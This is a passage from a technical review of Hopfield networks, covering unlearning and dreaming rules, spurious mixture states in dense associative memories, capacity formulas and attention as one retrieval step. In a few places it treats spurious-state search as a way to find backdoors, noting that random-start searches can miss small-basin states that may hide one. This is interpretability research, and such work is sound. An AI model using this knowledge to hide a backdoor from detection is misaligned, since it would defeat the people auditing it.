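Instead of labelling spurious states, a designer can try to weaken them. Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer proposed a way to do this in 1983, called unlearning. After storing the patterns, start the network from a random state and let it settle. Call the state it reaches S*, and change every weight by

wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ − (ε/N) Sᵢ\*Sⱼ\*

where ε is a small number. Then repeat from a new random start. This is Hebbian storage with a minus sign. In the same year, Crick and Mitchison suggested that dreaming sleep does something similar in the brain, which is why later versions of the method have names like "dreaming".

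Each unlearning step raises the energy of S* by about εN/2. It also raises the energy of any other state by q² times that amount, where q is the state's overlap with S*, so unrelated states are hardly affected. But a three-pattern mixture has an overlap of 1/2 with each of its memories, so unlearning the mixture raises the energy of each memory by a quarter as much.

The rule applies to S* whether it is a spurious state or a memory. Unlearning therefore weakens spurious states first only if random starts reach them more often than they reach memories, which depends on the load. In McCallum's 100-neuron network, 17% of random starts ended in spurious states with three stored patterns, 64% with ten and 92% with 14. In *Dreaming neural networks*, Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018) explain the trend by the number of spurious states, which grows exponentially and eventually outweighs the greater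 depth of individual memories. The method therefore works best on an overloaded network, where almost everything it subtracts is spurious.

*Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi, 2026) tracked unlearning in networks of 200 neurons. Above the Hebbian limit, the networks at first recalled nothing. As unlearning proceeded, memories became stable again, but with further steps the number of stable memories fell back to zero. Someone using the method therefore has to know when to stop, and networks with higher loads needed more steps to reach the peak.

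McCallum tested the equivalent of a perfect detector by using the list of stored patterns so that the network unlearned only spurious states. The network learned patterns one at a time and unlearned 50 states after each. Sparing the memories delayed the decline but did not prevent it. After 60 patterns, unlearning with or without this protection did worse than shrinking all the weights by a tenth before each new pattern. The newest pattern had the largest basin, and weakening it had helped make room for others.

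Detection was more useful for choosing which states to strengthen. McCallum let a network settle from random starts, used the stability ratio to pick out the states that looked learned, and retrained the network on them along with each new pattern. This raised the number of patterns it could keep to about 0.3N.

Spurious states also contain information about the memories. Three stored patterns produce four mixtures, not counting inverses. When McCallum stored three of those mixtures in an empty network, the three original patterns reappeared among its spurious states. Removing a mixture therefore removes some of the evidence of what the network had learned.

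### Dreaming and daydreaming

Later rules try to gain the benefits of unlearning without the need to stop in time. Fachechi and colleagues combine the removal of spurious states with the strengthening of memories in a single formula. If X is a table with one stored pattern in each column, and C is the table of overlaps between patterns, the weights after an amount t of dreaming are

W = (1/N) X (1 + t)(I + tC)⁻¹ Xᵀ

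where I is the identity matrix. At t = 0 this is Hebbian storage. Hebb's rule gives extra strength to features that many patterns share, and dreaming evens these strengths out. As t grows, W approaches a projection matrix, which leaves every stored pattern unchanged when it multiplies it. All the patterns are then stable, however long the dreaming continues. The drawback is that computing the limiting matrix directly requires the overlaps between all the patterns, which no single connection has access to.

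Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data*, use a simpler rule. At each step they pick a stored pattern A at random, let the network settle from a random start into S*, and update each weight by

wᵢⱼ ← wᵢⱼ + (aᵢaⱼ − Sᵢ\*Sⱼ\*) / (τN)

where a larger τ means slower learning. After every N steps they rescale the weights. The addition and the subtraction balance when each pair of neurons agrees as often in the settled states as in the stored patterns. Further steps then cause only small fluctuations, and the network keeps its memories. At a load of 0.4, it could correct cues in which about 15% of the neurons were wrong.

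Marinari and colleagues treat unlearning and daydreaming as special cases of one algorithm that alternates a number of learning steps with a number of dreaming steps. With unlimited weights, learning and dreaming have to balance almost exactly, and too much dreaming erases everything. Capping the size of each weight, as in biological connections, lowered the capacity, but a wide range of ratios of learning to dreaming worked, and the network gradually replaced old memories instead of losing them all at once.

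| Method | Capacity for random patterns, per neuron | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian storage | 0.138 | Sudden loss of all memories |
| Unlearning (Marinari and colleagues) | 0.59 with perfect recall; roughly 0.86 with up to 2% of neurons wrong | Too many steps erase the memories |
| Dreaming (Fachechi and colleagues) | 1 | Direct calculation needs all patterns at once |
| Daydreaming (Serricchio and colleagues) | 1 | Basins shrink to nothing at the limit |
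| Unlearning with capped weights (Marinari and colleagues) | about 0.14, compared with 0.04 without unlearning | Keeps only recent patterns |

In theory, a network with symmetric weights can store at most one random pattern per neuron. The limit can be higher for related patterns. When Serricchio and colleagues built patterns from a small set of shared features, the basins of attraction were still large at one pattern per neuron.

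They also trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reduced to 196 black-or-white pixels. It stored somewhere between 80 and 160 images almost perfectly. With more than 10,000 images, the individual images were no longer stable. Whether the network started from a training image or a new one, it settled in a state with an overlap of about 0.75 with that image. The overlap was about 0.85 when it started from the average image of a digit, so the attractors had moved close to prototypes. Even a rule designed to erase spurious states can therefore produce useful attractors that nobody stored.

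### What detection and removal require

Computing the stability ratio requires the input to every neuron, which in practice means access to all the weights. Unlearning also requires permission to change them. Choosing a threshold or training a classifier takes labelled states from similar networks, because the ratio changes with the load and the learning rule.

Both methods also require repeating one update rule until the state stops changing, which an ordinary transformer doesn't do within a single run. Even in a system that repeats one rule, a researcher would have to find a counterpart to a neuron's stability before using the ratio.

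Finally, a search from random starts finds a state only if at least one start leads to it. In one of McCallum's experiments, a 100-neuron network learned patterns in blocks of 40 and went through unlearning after each block. The latest 40 patterns were stable, but only 132 of a million random starts ended in a learned pattern. If those 132 were spread evenly over the 40 patterns, finding a particular pattern with 95% probability would take about 900,000 starts. Such a search can easily miss a state with a small basin, and a backdoor may be such a state.

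## Dense associative memories: more capacity and more mixtures

The Hopfield network's storage limit depends on its energy function as well as on Hebb's rule. Apart from constants, the energy is minus the sum of the squared overlaps, and squaring does too little to separate one perfect match from a crowd of weak ones. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a steeper function F:

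E = −[F(m₁) + F(m₂) + F(m₃) + …]

As before, m₁, m₂ and so on are the overlaps of the current state with the stored patterns. Setting F(m) = m²/2 gives Hopfield's network. Using a higher power, F(m) = mᵏ/k with k above 2, or an exponential gives a dense associative memory. Physicists had already studied similar polynomial models in the 1980s.

To update a neuron, the network compares the energy with that neuron on and off and picks the lower one. For a polynomial F in a large network, this means taking the sign of

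hᵢ = aᵢF′(m₁) + bᵢF′(m₂) + cᵢF′(m₃) + …

where F′ is the slope of F. Each pattern votes for its own value at neuron i, and the slope sets the weight of the vote. In Hopfield's network the weight is simply the overlap.

### Why a steeper function reduces crosstalk

Suppose a network of 1,000 neurons is in stored pattern A. Pattern A contributes to each neuron's update with weight 1. An unrelated pattern has an overlap of about 0.03 with A, so it contributes with weight 0.03 in Hopfield's network, 0.001 with a cubic F and 0.00003 with a quartic F. Crosstalk is the sum of the contributions from unrelated patterns, so a steeper F lets the network store many more patterns before crosstalk outweighs A's contribution.

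Krotov and Hopfield's smallest example has three neurons and four patterns, which are the rows of the truth table for "exclusive or". The third neuron is on if exactly one of the other two is on. With a quadratic F, all eight possible states have the same energy, so the network cannot separate correct states from incorrect ones. With a cubic F, the four correct states share one energy and the four incorrect states share a higher one. The network then completes every row correctly, even though it stores more patterns than it has neurons.

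The cubic function also removes one family of unintended attractors, the inverses of the memories. These are stable when F is any even power, as in Hopfield's network, but not when F is cubic or exponential, because its value then depends on the sign of the overlap.

### Three measures of capacity

If p is the number of patterns and k the degree of the polynomial, the crosstalk at a stored pattern has variance (2k − 3)!! · p / Nᵏ⁻¹. The double factorial is the product of the odd numbers up to 2k − 3, which is 1 for a quadratic F, 3 for a cubic and 15 for a quartic. Krotov and Hopfield derived two limits from this. If a small share of neurons may be wrong, the capacity grows as Nᵏ⁻¹. If one given pattern must be stable without any error, the limit is

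p = Nᵏ⁻¹ / (2 (2k − 3)!! ln N)

Requiring every pattern to be free of errors is stricter. Adding up the chances of failure over all patterns divides this limit by k. For 1,000 neurons, the formulas give these approximate numbers of patterns:

| F | 0.5% of neurons may be wrong | One given pattern stable | All patterns stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 150 | 72 | 36 |
| Cubic | 50,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |
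| Quartic | 10 million | 4.8 million | 1.2 million |

The 150 is slightly above the exact limit of 138 because the estimate ignores feedback. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues proved the formula for one given pattern in a closely related polynomial model in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017). They then replaced the polynomial with an exponential, F(m) = exp(Nm), and proved that all patterns are stable with probability approaching 1 as long as their number grows more slowly than exp(0.347N). For 1,000 neurons, that is about 10¹⁵⁰ patterns.

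The limit is 2^(N/2) patterns, which is about when a random list starts to contain pairs that differ at a single neuron. The two patterns in such a pair can't both be energy minima unless their energies are exactly equal. A given pattern can remain stable beyond this limit because it is unlikely to be in such a pair, and Gayrard proved that it does so up to about exp(0.675N) patterns.

A stable pattern is of little use as a memory if only the pattern itself leads to it. Demircigil and colleagues therefore also asked how many patterns the exponential network can hold if it must repair damaged cues. If a share ρ of the neurons is flipped at random, one update of each neuron restores the pattern as long as p stays below exp(αN), where

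α < ½ I(1 − 2ρ), with I(x) = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

The exponent falls from 0.347 to 0.184 with 10% of the neurons flipped, to 0.065 with 25%, and to 0.010 with 40%. Capacity is exponential in every case, but larger basins greatly reduce it. *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (2025) reports the same trade-off for a variant of the network.

Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, analysed a version with continuous neurons, whose update has the same form as attention. Its energy contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, one for each pattern. In a large network the largest term dominates this sum, so the target pattern's term either outweighs all the others combined or contributes almost nothing. If it outweighs them, a single update recovers the pattern exactly. This all-or-nothing behaviour let them calculate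 the limit for a typical pattern without following the network's dynamics.

Capacity depends on how the patterns are distributed. For patterns with normally distributed entries, the network can retrieve a typical pattern when it stores up to exp(0.5N) patterns, but Lucibello and Mézard could guarantee retrieval of every pattern only up to exp(0.173N). The limits differ because these patterns vary in length, and crosstalk overwhelms the rare short ones sooner. If all patterns have the same length, the two limits are equal, and making the exponential steeper raises them indefinitely but shrinks the basins. If the dot products are divided by √N, as in transformers, capacity grows only as the exponential of √N.

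Far below these limits, the basins are very wide. For a million patterns and 1,000 neurons, Lucibello and Mézard's formula for light loads implies that retrieval succeeds from a random start whose overlap with the target pattern is only about 0.17. They did not analyse worst-case starts.

In *Free energy landscape of Dense Associative Memory*, Sumedha and Singh (2026) found that in polynomial memories with k above 2, a starting state with no overlap with the target never moves toward it, no matter how few patterns the network stores. Their equation implies that at a load p/Nᵏ⁻¹ of 0.05, retrieval requires a starting overlap above 0.29 for a cubic F, 0.55 for a quartic and 0.89 for degree 10. The higher-degree networks hold vastly more patterns at this load, so the comparison shows how much closer a cue must be to the target when their full capacity is used. With a fixed number of patterns,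 the required overlap shrinks toward zero as the network grows.

### Mixtures as votes with tie-breaks

Dense memories can still have spurious states even though a steeper F reduces crosstalk, because mixtures do not come from crosstalk. Reducing crosstalk can protect mixtures just as it protects memories.

Gayrard gives a recipe for mixtures that works for any F of this type. It divides an odd number of patterns into ordered groups, all of even size except the last. Each neuron takes the majority value of the first group that is not tied at that neuron. The last group cannot tie because its size is odd.

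A mixture of five patterns can have A and B in one group and C, D and E in another. A and B agree at half of the neurons, and there the state takes their common value. At the other half, it takes the majority value of C, D and E. The state's overlap with A is therefore 1/2, because it matches A at the first half of the neurons and is unrelated to A at the other half. The same holds for B. A majority of three patterns has an overlap of 1/2 with each of them, but C, D and E decide only half of the neurons, so their overlaps are 1/4.

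In general, a group of n patterns has a factor

α(n) = 2¹⁻ⁿ × C(n − 1, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the brackets mean rounding down. The factor is 1 for one pattern, 1/2 for two or three, and 3/8 for four or five. The overlap of each pattern in a group is the product of the factors of its own group and all earlier ones.

Whether the state is a fixed point depends on F. If A and B agree, their votes have a combined weight of 2F′(1/2), and the most that C, D and E can muster against them is 3F′(1/4). The recipe therefore needs

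2F′(1/2) > 3F′(1/4)

This inequality is 1 > 3/4 for a quadratic F and 1/2 > 3/16 for a cubic F, so both satisfy it. With more groups, every group except the last has its own such inequality, which requires the smallest possible majority in that group, 2, to outweigh the combined vote of all later groups.

A steeper F makes these inequalities easier to satisfy because it gives relatively less weight to the small overlaps of the later groups. Splitting nine patterns into groups of two and seven violates the inequalities for a quadratic F (1 < 35/32) but satisfies them for a cubic one (0.5 > 0.17). Gayrard proved that every split satisfies them for cubic and higher powers. The quadratic and steeper functions allow the same kinds of mixture for up to seven patterns, but for nine patterns the quadratic allows only six of the eight distinct kinds.

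A network can have more kinds of mixture without having more mixtures in total. With five stored patterns, the recipe gives 442 states for a quadratic or quartic F, counting the memories and all versions with inverted patterns. It gives only 26 for a cubic F, which allows no inverted patterns. But dense memories are meant to hold many patterns, and the number of mixtures of n patterns grows roughly as pⁿ, where p is the number of stored patterns. With 1,500 stored patterns, a cubic network has more than 500 million possible three-pattern mixtures.

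The recipe may not find every mixture. Gayrard conjectures that it does, partly because it reproduces all the stable mixtures that Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky found numerically in Hopfield's network. The conjecture covers only states with a marked overlap with a few patterns, so it excludes spin-glass states.

### How much storage a mixture can survive

A mixture also has to withstand crosstalk from the patterns outside it. For polynomial functions, Gayrard proved that one given mixture is stable, with a probability approaching 1, if

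p < C² Nᵏ⁻¹ / (2 (2k − 3)!! ln N)

where C is the weakest input that supports any neuron. A memory has C = 1, which gives back the earlier formula for one pattern. A three-pattern mixture has C = 1/2 for a quadratic F, 1/4 for a cubic and 1/8 for a quartic. For 1,000 neurons, a given state is safe up to roughly these numbers of stored patterns:

| F | Memory | Three-pattern mixture | Five patterns, split 2 and 3 |
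|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 72 | 18 | 5 |
| Cubic | 24,000 | 1,500 | 94 |
| Quartic | 4.8 million | 75,000 | 1,200 |

As F gets steeper, mixtures remain stable with far more stored patterns, but their limit becomes a smaller fraction of the memories' limit. For a three-pattern mixture, that fraction is a quarter with a quadratic F and a sixty-fourth with a quartic. A quartic network filled close to its capacity may therefore have few of these mixtures, but one storing 50,000 patterns should be expected to have them.

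These are sufficient conditions, not thresholds. A mixture may remain stable beyond them, and one with a few wrong neurons certainly can. In Hopfield's network, for example, three-pattern mixtures persist up to a load of about 0.03 according to the exact theory, or 30 patterns in 1,000 neurons. The conditions apply to one mixture chosen in advance, but Gayrard gives a stricter version that covers all mixtures of a given size at once.

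Steeper functions make mixtures easier to recognise by their energy. With a quadratic F, a three-pattern mixture is 75% as deep as a memory. This falls to 37.5% with a cubic F and 19% with a quartic. Gayrard proved that the gap in depth between mixtures and memories grows with the degree of F as long as the other patterns contribute little energy, which confirms an earlier observation by Krotov and Hopfield.

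Mixtures can be stable even when stored patterns have large basins. In a lightly loaded cubic network, flipping a random quarter of A's neurons gives a cue that leads back to A. The mixture of A, B and C also differs from A at a quarter of the neurons, but it is stable because it matches both B and C wherever it differs from A. Researchers who measure basins only with random noise will almost never start from such a state.

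### The exponential case

Gayrard states a similar theorem for F(m) = exp(βNm), where the inverse temperature β sets the steepness. For β of at least 1/2, the guarantee for one given pattern holds up to about exp(0.347N) stored patterns, and the guarantee for a three-pattern mixture holds up to about exp(0.065N). With 1,000 neurons, the theorem would allow such a mixture to coexist with about 10²⁸ stored patterns. These limits are also only sufficient conditions, and an improved bound for a single pattern reaches exp(0.675N).

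However, a direct calculation contradicts the result for mixtures. Suppose that the majority state of A, B and C has an overlap of exactly 1/2 with each. All three contribute equally to the energy, say one unit each. Flipping a neuron at which only A differs from the state multiplies A's contribution by exp(2β) and the contributions of B and C by exp(−2β). At β = 1 the total rises from 3 units to 7.7, so the energy falls and the network makes the flip. Each further flip of this kind increases A's contribution, until the network reaches A.

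A β below about 0.35 would prevent this if the three overlaps were exactly equal. But in random patterns they typically differ by about 1/√N, and the exponential turns this difference into a factor that grows exponentially with √N, so one pattern dominates the other two. A polynomial F avoids this problem because a small difference in overlap changes the weight of a vote only slightly. Therefore exp(0.065N) is not good evidence that exponential memories have three-pattern mixtures, at least for random patterns.

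Large capacity does not generally eliminate spurious states, though the belief that it does is partly right for one energy function. With 1,000 neurons, a quartic memory can hold 50 patterns per neuron, more than 300 times the Hebbian limit, and still have stable mixtures. Memories with exponential capacity can also have unintended attractors if their energy function has a different shape.

### New minima beside exact memories

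Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, designed a memory that keeps every stored pattern exactly and also creates new minima. Its states are continuous vectors, and its energy is

E(x) = −(1/β) log(ε + Σ max(0, 1 − (β/2) × |x − pattern|²))

The sum runs over all patterns, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the energy finite. The name comes from the Epanechnikov kernel, a bump-shaped function that statisticians use to estimate a probability distribution from samples. Unlike an exponential, the kernel is exactly zero beyond a distance of √(2/β), so each pattern influences only nearby points.

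Two patterns at positions 0 and 1.5 on a line, with β = 2, each have a reach of 1. Neither reaches the other, so the minima at 0 and 1.5 stay in place. But both patterns reach the points between 0.5 and 1, and their combined pull creates a third minimum at 0.75. A state that starts anywhere between 0.5 and 1 ends there. In general, new minima lie at the average of a group of patterns, provided that exactly those patterns reach that point.

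The new minimum at 0.75 is slightly shallower than the two memories. If the patterns are only 1.2 apart, both are still exact minima, but the new minimum between them is deeper than either. A researcher therefore can't rely on energy to tell stored states from unstored ones here. Counting the patterns within reach of each minimum does distinguish them, because a memory has only itself within reach and a new minimum has at least two patterns, but this test requires the list of stored patterns.

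Hoover and colleagues proved that such a memory can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension and still have new minima. They contrast it with the exponential version, which in their one-dimensional illustration either has a minimum near each pattern or merges neighbouring ones. In two dimensions, however, the exponential version can have a fourth minimum at the centre of three patterns placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, though only for a narrow range of β. Their statement that it never has more minima than patterns is therefore too strong. Their narrower result still holds, because at any finite β the exponential version's minima for stored patterns lie near those patterns but not exactly on them.

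In experiments with random patterns, Hoover and colleagues checked the average of every possible subset. For some values of β, the new minima outnumbered the stored patterns by orders of magnitude while more than 60% of the patterns were still retrievable. They also stored 40 small photographs, each compressed into 256 numbers by a separate neural network. All 40 remained retrievable, and many of the new minima decoded into plausible images, although some were blurry. The memory itself can produce only averages of what it stores, and Hoover and colleagues attribute much of the apparent creativity to the compression, which arranges images so that an average of two often looks like a third image.

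They distinguish these "emergent" minima from classical spurious states, which they say appear when a memory is filled beyond its capacity. That description fits spin-glass states better than mixtures, which occur in Hopfield's network with as few as three stored patterns. Like prototypes, the emergent minima are spurious in the strict sense even when they are useful.

The paper also compares them with hallucinations in language models, meaning confident false statements, especially by a model that gives the correct fact in other settings. In this analogy, two or more stored facts interfere, and the system settles in a minimum that resembles them but corresponds to no fact. The correct facts are still stored and retrievable, so the error does not show that the model lacks them.

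Hoover and colleagues present this as an analogy and did not test it on a language model. They note that it assumes an explicit energy function and a known set of stored facts, and a language model has neither. The analogy also covers only some errors. A model that repeats a falsehood from its training data is recalling a stored item, and one that guesses about something it never encountered may not be blending particular facts. To test the analogy, researchers would have to identify the facts that interfere and use them to predict the false answer before the model gives it.

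## Attention as one step of memory retrieval

Nobody has found an energy function for an ordinary language model as a whole, but attention, one of its parts, comes close to having one. *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl et al., 2020) adapted the exponential dense memory, whose neurons are only on or off, to continuous vectors. The resulting update rule has the same form as attention.

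### The energy and its update

The memory stores N patterns, which form the columns of a matrix X. Its state is a vector ξ (the Greek letter xi), and its energy is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½|ξ|² + constant

The sum runs over all patterns xᵢ. Its logarithm divided by β, known as log-sum-exp, is a smooth maximum, which for large β is close to the largest dot product between the state and any pattern. The first term therefore lowers the energy of states that point in the same direction as some pattern. The second term keeps the state from growing without limit, a problem that doesn't arise with on-off neurons.

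To derive the update, replace the log-sum-exp by its tangent at the current state, a straight-line approximation with the same height and slope. The slope is X softmax(βXᵀξ), an average of the patterns under softmax weights. This leaves a simple quadratic function, and its lowest point is

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

This step never raises the energy. The log-sum-exp curves upward, so it never lies below its tangent. It enters the energy with a minus sign, so the true energy never lies above the approximation. The two are equal at the old state, and the approximation is lowest at the new state, so the true energy at the new state is no higher than at the old one. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that under repeated updates the energy converges to its value at a stationary point. The stationary point is usually a minimum, but it can be a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum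 in others.

The softmax weights are the same as in attention when the patterns are keys, the state is a query and β = 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Attention averages values instead of keys, so Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the averaged keys by one more matrix to get the attention output.

### Three kinds of fixed point

A pattern that is very different from all the others has a fixed point close to it. If several patterns resemble each other and differ from the rest, the state can settle at a fixed point near their average, and Ramsauer and colleagues call this fixed point a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, there is a single fixed point close to the average of all of them.

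The keys (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0) are enough to produce all three kinds. All have length 1, the first two are similar, and the third is far from both.

| β | Stable fixed points | One update from (1, 0) | Final state from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one, near the average of all three keys | (0.34, 0.21) | (0.29, 0.20) |
| 5 | one near the midpoint of the first two keys, one near the third key | (0.946, 0.161) | (0.900, 0.300) |
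| 20 | one near each key | (0.996, 0.011) | (0.996, 0.013) |

The midpoint of the first two keys is stable as long as β is below about 10. This follows from a form of the energy that Ramsauer and colleagues use to count its minima. When all patterns have the same length, exp(−βE) is proportional to a sum of bell curves with variance 1/β, one centred on each pattern, and the energy's minima are the peaks of this sum. Two equal bell curves merge into a single peak when their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. The third key is too far away to matter, and the first two are √0.4 ≈ 0.63 apart, which equals two standard deviations, or 2/√β, at β = 10.

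At β = 5, the first update from (1, 0) gives the first key a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The difference between the weights is 0.46, and it roughly halves with each further update as the state approaches the midpoint between the keys. A single update therefore covers a little more than half the distance to the midpoint. At β = 20, the first key gets a weight of 0.98, and one update brings the state within about 0.002 of its fixed point. That fixed point is 0.013 away from the key, so even full convergence doesn't return the stored pattern exactly.

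One update therefore closely approximates the converged result only when the patterns are well separated relative to β. Ramsauer and colleagues measure a pattern's separation by Δ, its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern, and prove that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as βΔ grows. For the first key, Δ is only 0.2, so βΔ is 1 at β = 5 and 4 at β = 20.

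For two keys of length M and cosine similarity c, the split occurs at β = 2/(M²(1 − c)). An attention head with 64-entry keys has β = 1/8. By this formula, it would have separate fixed points for two keys with a similarity of 0.8 only if the keys were longer than about 8.9. In a transformer, the learned matrices set the lengths of the keys, so training can change which keys merge even though β is fixed.

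### What the capacity theorem guarantees

Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that the number of patterns the memory can store grows exponentially with the dimension d. They assume random patterns of equal length, M = K√(d − 1), and allow a small probability p that the guarantee fails. The memory can then store at least

N = √p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends on β, K, p and d and must be large enough for the theorem to apply. "Stored" has a relaxed meaning here. Each pattern needs a surrounding sphere that doesn't overlap the others and contains a single fixed point to which every state in the sphere converges. The fixed point can differ slightly from the pattern.

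The paper gives two numerical cases, both with β = 1 and p = 0.001. In 20 dimensions with K = 3, c is 3.15, and the formula guarantees about 7 patterns. In 75 dimensions with K = 1, c is 1.37, and it guarantees about 11. The exponential growth produces large numbers only in much higher dimensions, such as about 10³⁰ patterns in 1,000 dimensions with K = 1.

Attention heads usually work in far fewer dimensions than that. For 64-entry keys of length about 8 with β = 1/8, the theorem's condition on c fails at p = 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Such a head may still store patterns, because the theorem gives only a lower bound, but the theorem is not evidence that a real attention head can separate an enormous number of tokens. The keys in a real text are also not random, because texts repeat words and return to the same topics.

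### Sorting BERT's attention heads

Ramsauer and colleagues used the three kinds of fixed point to sort the heads of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which reads a whole passage at once instead of writing text from left to right. For each head, they found the smallest number of tokens that together received 90% of its attention. They took the median of this number over many sequences and used it to divide the heads into four classes.

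| Class | Tokens needed, out of 512 | Where common |
|---|---|---|
| Very large metastable state or global average | more than 256 | first layers |
| Large metastable state | 65 to 256 | layers 3 to 5 |
| Medium metastable state | 17 to 64 | last layers |
| Small metastable state or single pattern | 16 or fewer | layers 6 to 8 |

Ramsauer and colleagues also followed a smaller BERT model during training. Many heads in its middle layers moved into the last class after 9,000 to 10,000 steps, at about the same time as the model's error dropped sharply. The researchers proposed replacing the heads in the lowest layers with a fixed bell-shaped average over positions, because those heads spread their attention so widely. A replacement head needs 1,024 adjustable numbers to compute its weights, while a normal one needs 98,304.

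The sorting describes how widely heads spread their attention, but it doesn't locate fixed points. At β = 20, a query at (0.9, 0.3), the midpoint of the first two keys in the example, gives each of them half the attention, so the count is two. But the midpoint is not stable, and the stable states lie near single keys. At β = 5, the count can be too low. The query (2, −1) gives the first key more than 99% of the attention, so the count is one, but repeated updates would lead to the blend. To find which fixed point a query leads to, a researcher would have to repeat the update with the same keys.

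More recent studies measure attention differently and do not repeat the BERT sorting, but they reveal another problem with it. In many language models, a head puts much of its attention on a "sink", often the first token, when no other token is useful. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B and found that 60% of the attention went to sink tokens. The BERT sorting would count a head that puts 92% of its attention on a sink as retrieving a single pattern, even though the sink's value contributes almost nothing.

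The first token has a large effect on average attention figures. One such figure is entropy, which measures how widely the attention weights are spread. In an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model, *Contribution Weights* (2026) measured an entropy of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to an even spread over about 3 tokens and 14 tokens.

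Few heads in Mistral-7B have a single clear function once the sinks are excluded. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorted the heads' remaining attention into twelve operations, such as finding a matching bracket. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of that attention. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) looked for heads that retrieve information from far back in the text. In two Qwen3 models, there were few such heads, mostly in later layers, and their scores barely changed between documents.

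Like the BERT study, these results show that heads differ and that their roles change with depth, but not that the heads are near fixed points of an energy function. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that some heads, such as one that always attends to the previous token, are entirely predictable from token types and how often they occur together. Induction heads, which match the current pattern to an earlier occurrence, depart strongly from such predictions. They are closer to a memory that finds an item by its content, so testing the theory on them would be better than testing it on an average over all heads.

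### The stored patterns are the prompt

The main objection to applying this theory to unintended behaviour is that the stored patterns in the attention energy are keys, so every new prompt produces a new energy landscape. Kawata and Suzuki (2026) make this explicit in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, where they define the memory task as finding one document among several in the context and then making a prediction from it.

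A spurious state of this energy is thus a blend of tokens in the context, and it disappears when the prompt changes. Memorized text and backdoors persist across prompts because they are in the weights. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (2024) uses the same 90% count as the BERT study but warns that calling input tokens "memories" in the traditional sense is misleading. Ramsauer and colleagues designed a layer whose stored patterns are learned and stay the same for every input, but it is a different component from ordinary attention. Storage in a transformer's weights needs its own analysis.

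Blending values from the context can still cause errors. Suppose a prompt lists phone numbers for two people with similar names. If a head's keys for the two names are nearly identical, the head will average their values, which may mix up the numbers. This averaging follows from the softmax formula for a single step, so the theory of fixed points adds to the explanation only if the model repeats the step.

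An ordinary transformer doesn't repeat the same retrieval step, because each layer has its own matrices and keys. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* that attention matches memory retrieval only when the memory applies its update exactly once. Models that reuse the same block of layers are a separate case.

Even within a layer, the output of attention can't serve as the next query, because it is an average of values, which may represent entirely different information from the keys. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) states that attention exactly matches one step of Hopfield retrieval for a single head whose projection matrices are identity matrices. *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (2024) instead relates attention to an asymmetric Hopfield network, which is not guaranteed to settle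 into a stable state.

A real layer also has several heads, each with its own keys and energy. The model adds their outputs, so one head can move a vector that is at a fixed point of another. It then adds the sum to the hidden state, whereas the memory's update would replace it. The feed-forward network changes the vector again before the next attention step.

### When a blend is the best answer

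One reply to the objection about single steps is that a transformer may not need to converge. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) studies the task of cleaning up a noisy vector. Each prompt contains many clean samples from an unknown distribution, followed by one sample with random noise added. The network has to estimate the last sample without its noise.

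The three-key example shows why one step can be better than full retrieval. Suppose the original vector was one of the three keys, each equally likely, the noise has variance 0.2 in each direction, and the observed vector is (1, 0). By Bayes' rule, the original was the first key with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. These probabilities equal the attention weights when β is 1 divided by the noise variance, which here is 5. One update therefore returns the average of the keys weighted by these probabilities, which is the estimate with the lowest expected squared error.

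| Estimate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One update, (0.946, 0.161) | 0.079 |
| Full convergence, (0.9, 0.3) | 0.100 |
| First key, (1, 0) | 0.108 |

Further updates make the estimate worse. They move every query that starts near the first two keys to the same midpoint, so the result no longer depends on what the network observed. Retrieving the nearest key exactly also does worse because it ignores the chance that the original was the second key.

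Smart and colleagues proved that one attention step approaches the best possible estimate as the number of clean samples grows, provided the samples from each distribution all have the same length. They also trained one-layer networks on prompts with 500 clean samples of 16 numbers each. When the samples came from spheres or tight clusters, the query-key and value matrices came close to multiples of the identity matrix, as the theory predicts. On the cluster task, the learned β was about 5.1. The formula for extremely tight clusters gives 10, but both values lie in the same broad range of low error.

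This result weakens the assumption that a blended output is a retrieval failure. If the model is uncertain between two similar items, a blend can be the correct summary of that uncertainty. But the result applies to tasks where an approximate answer is useful. Averaging two phone numbers, for example, usually gives an unassigned number, so squared error is a poor measure of success for that task. Smart and colleagues leave open whether networks with many layers carry out several retrieval steps of this kind.

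### Removing blends with sparse attention

Another response is to replace the softmax. Softmax gives every pattern some weight, which is why its fixed points slightly miss the patterns. Hu and colleagues used sparsemax instead, which subtracts a threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, so patterns with low scores have no influence. The threshold is chosen so that the remaining weights add up to 1.

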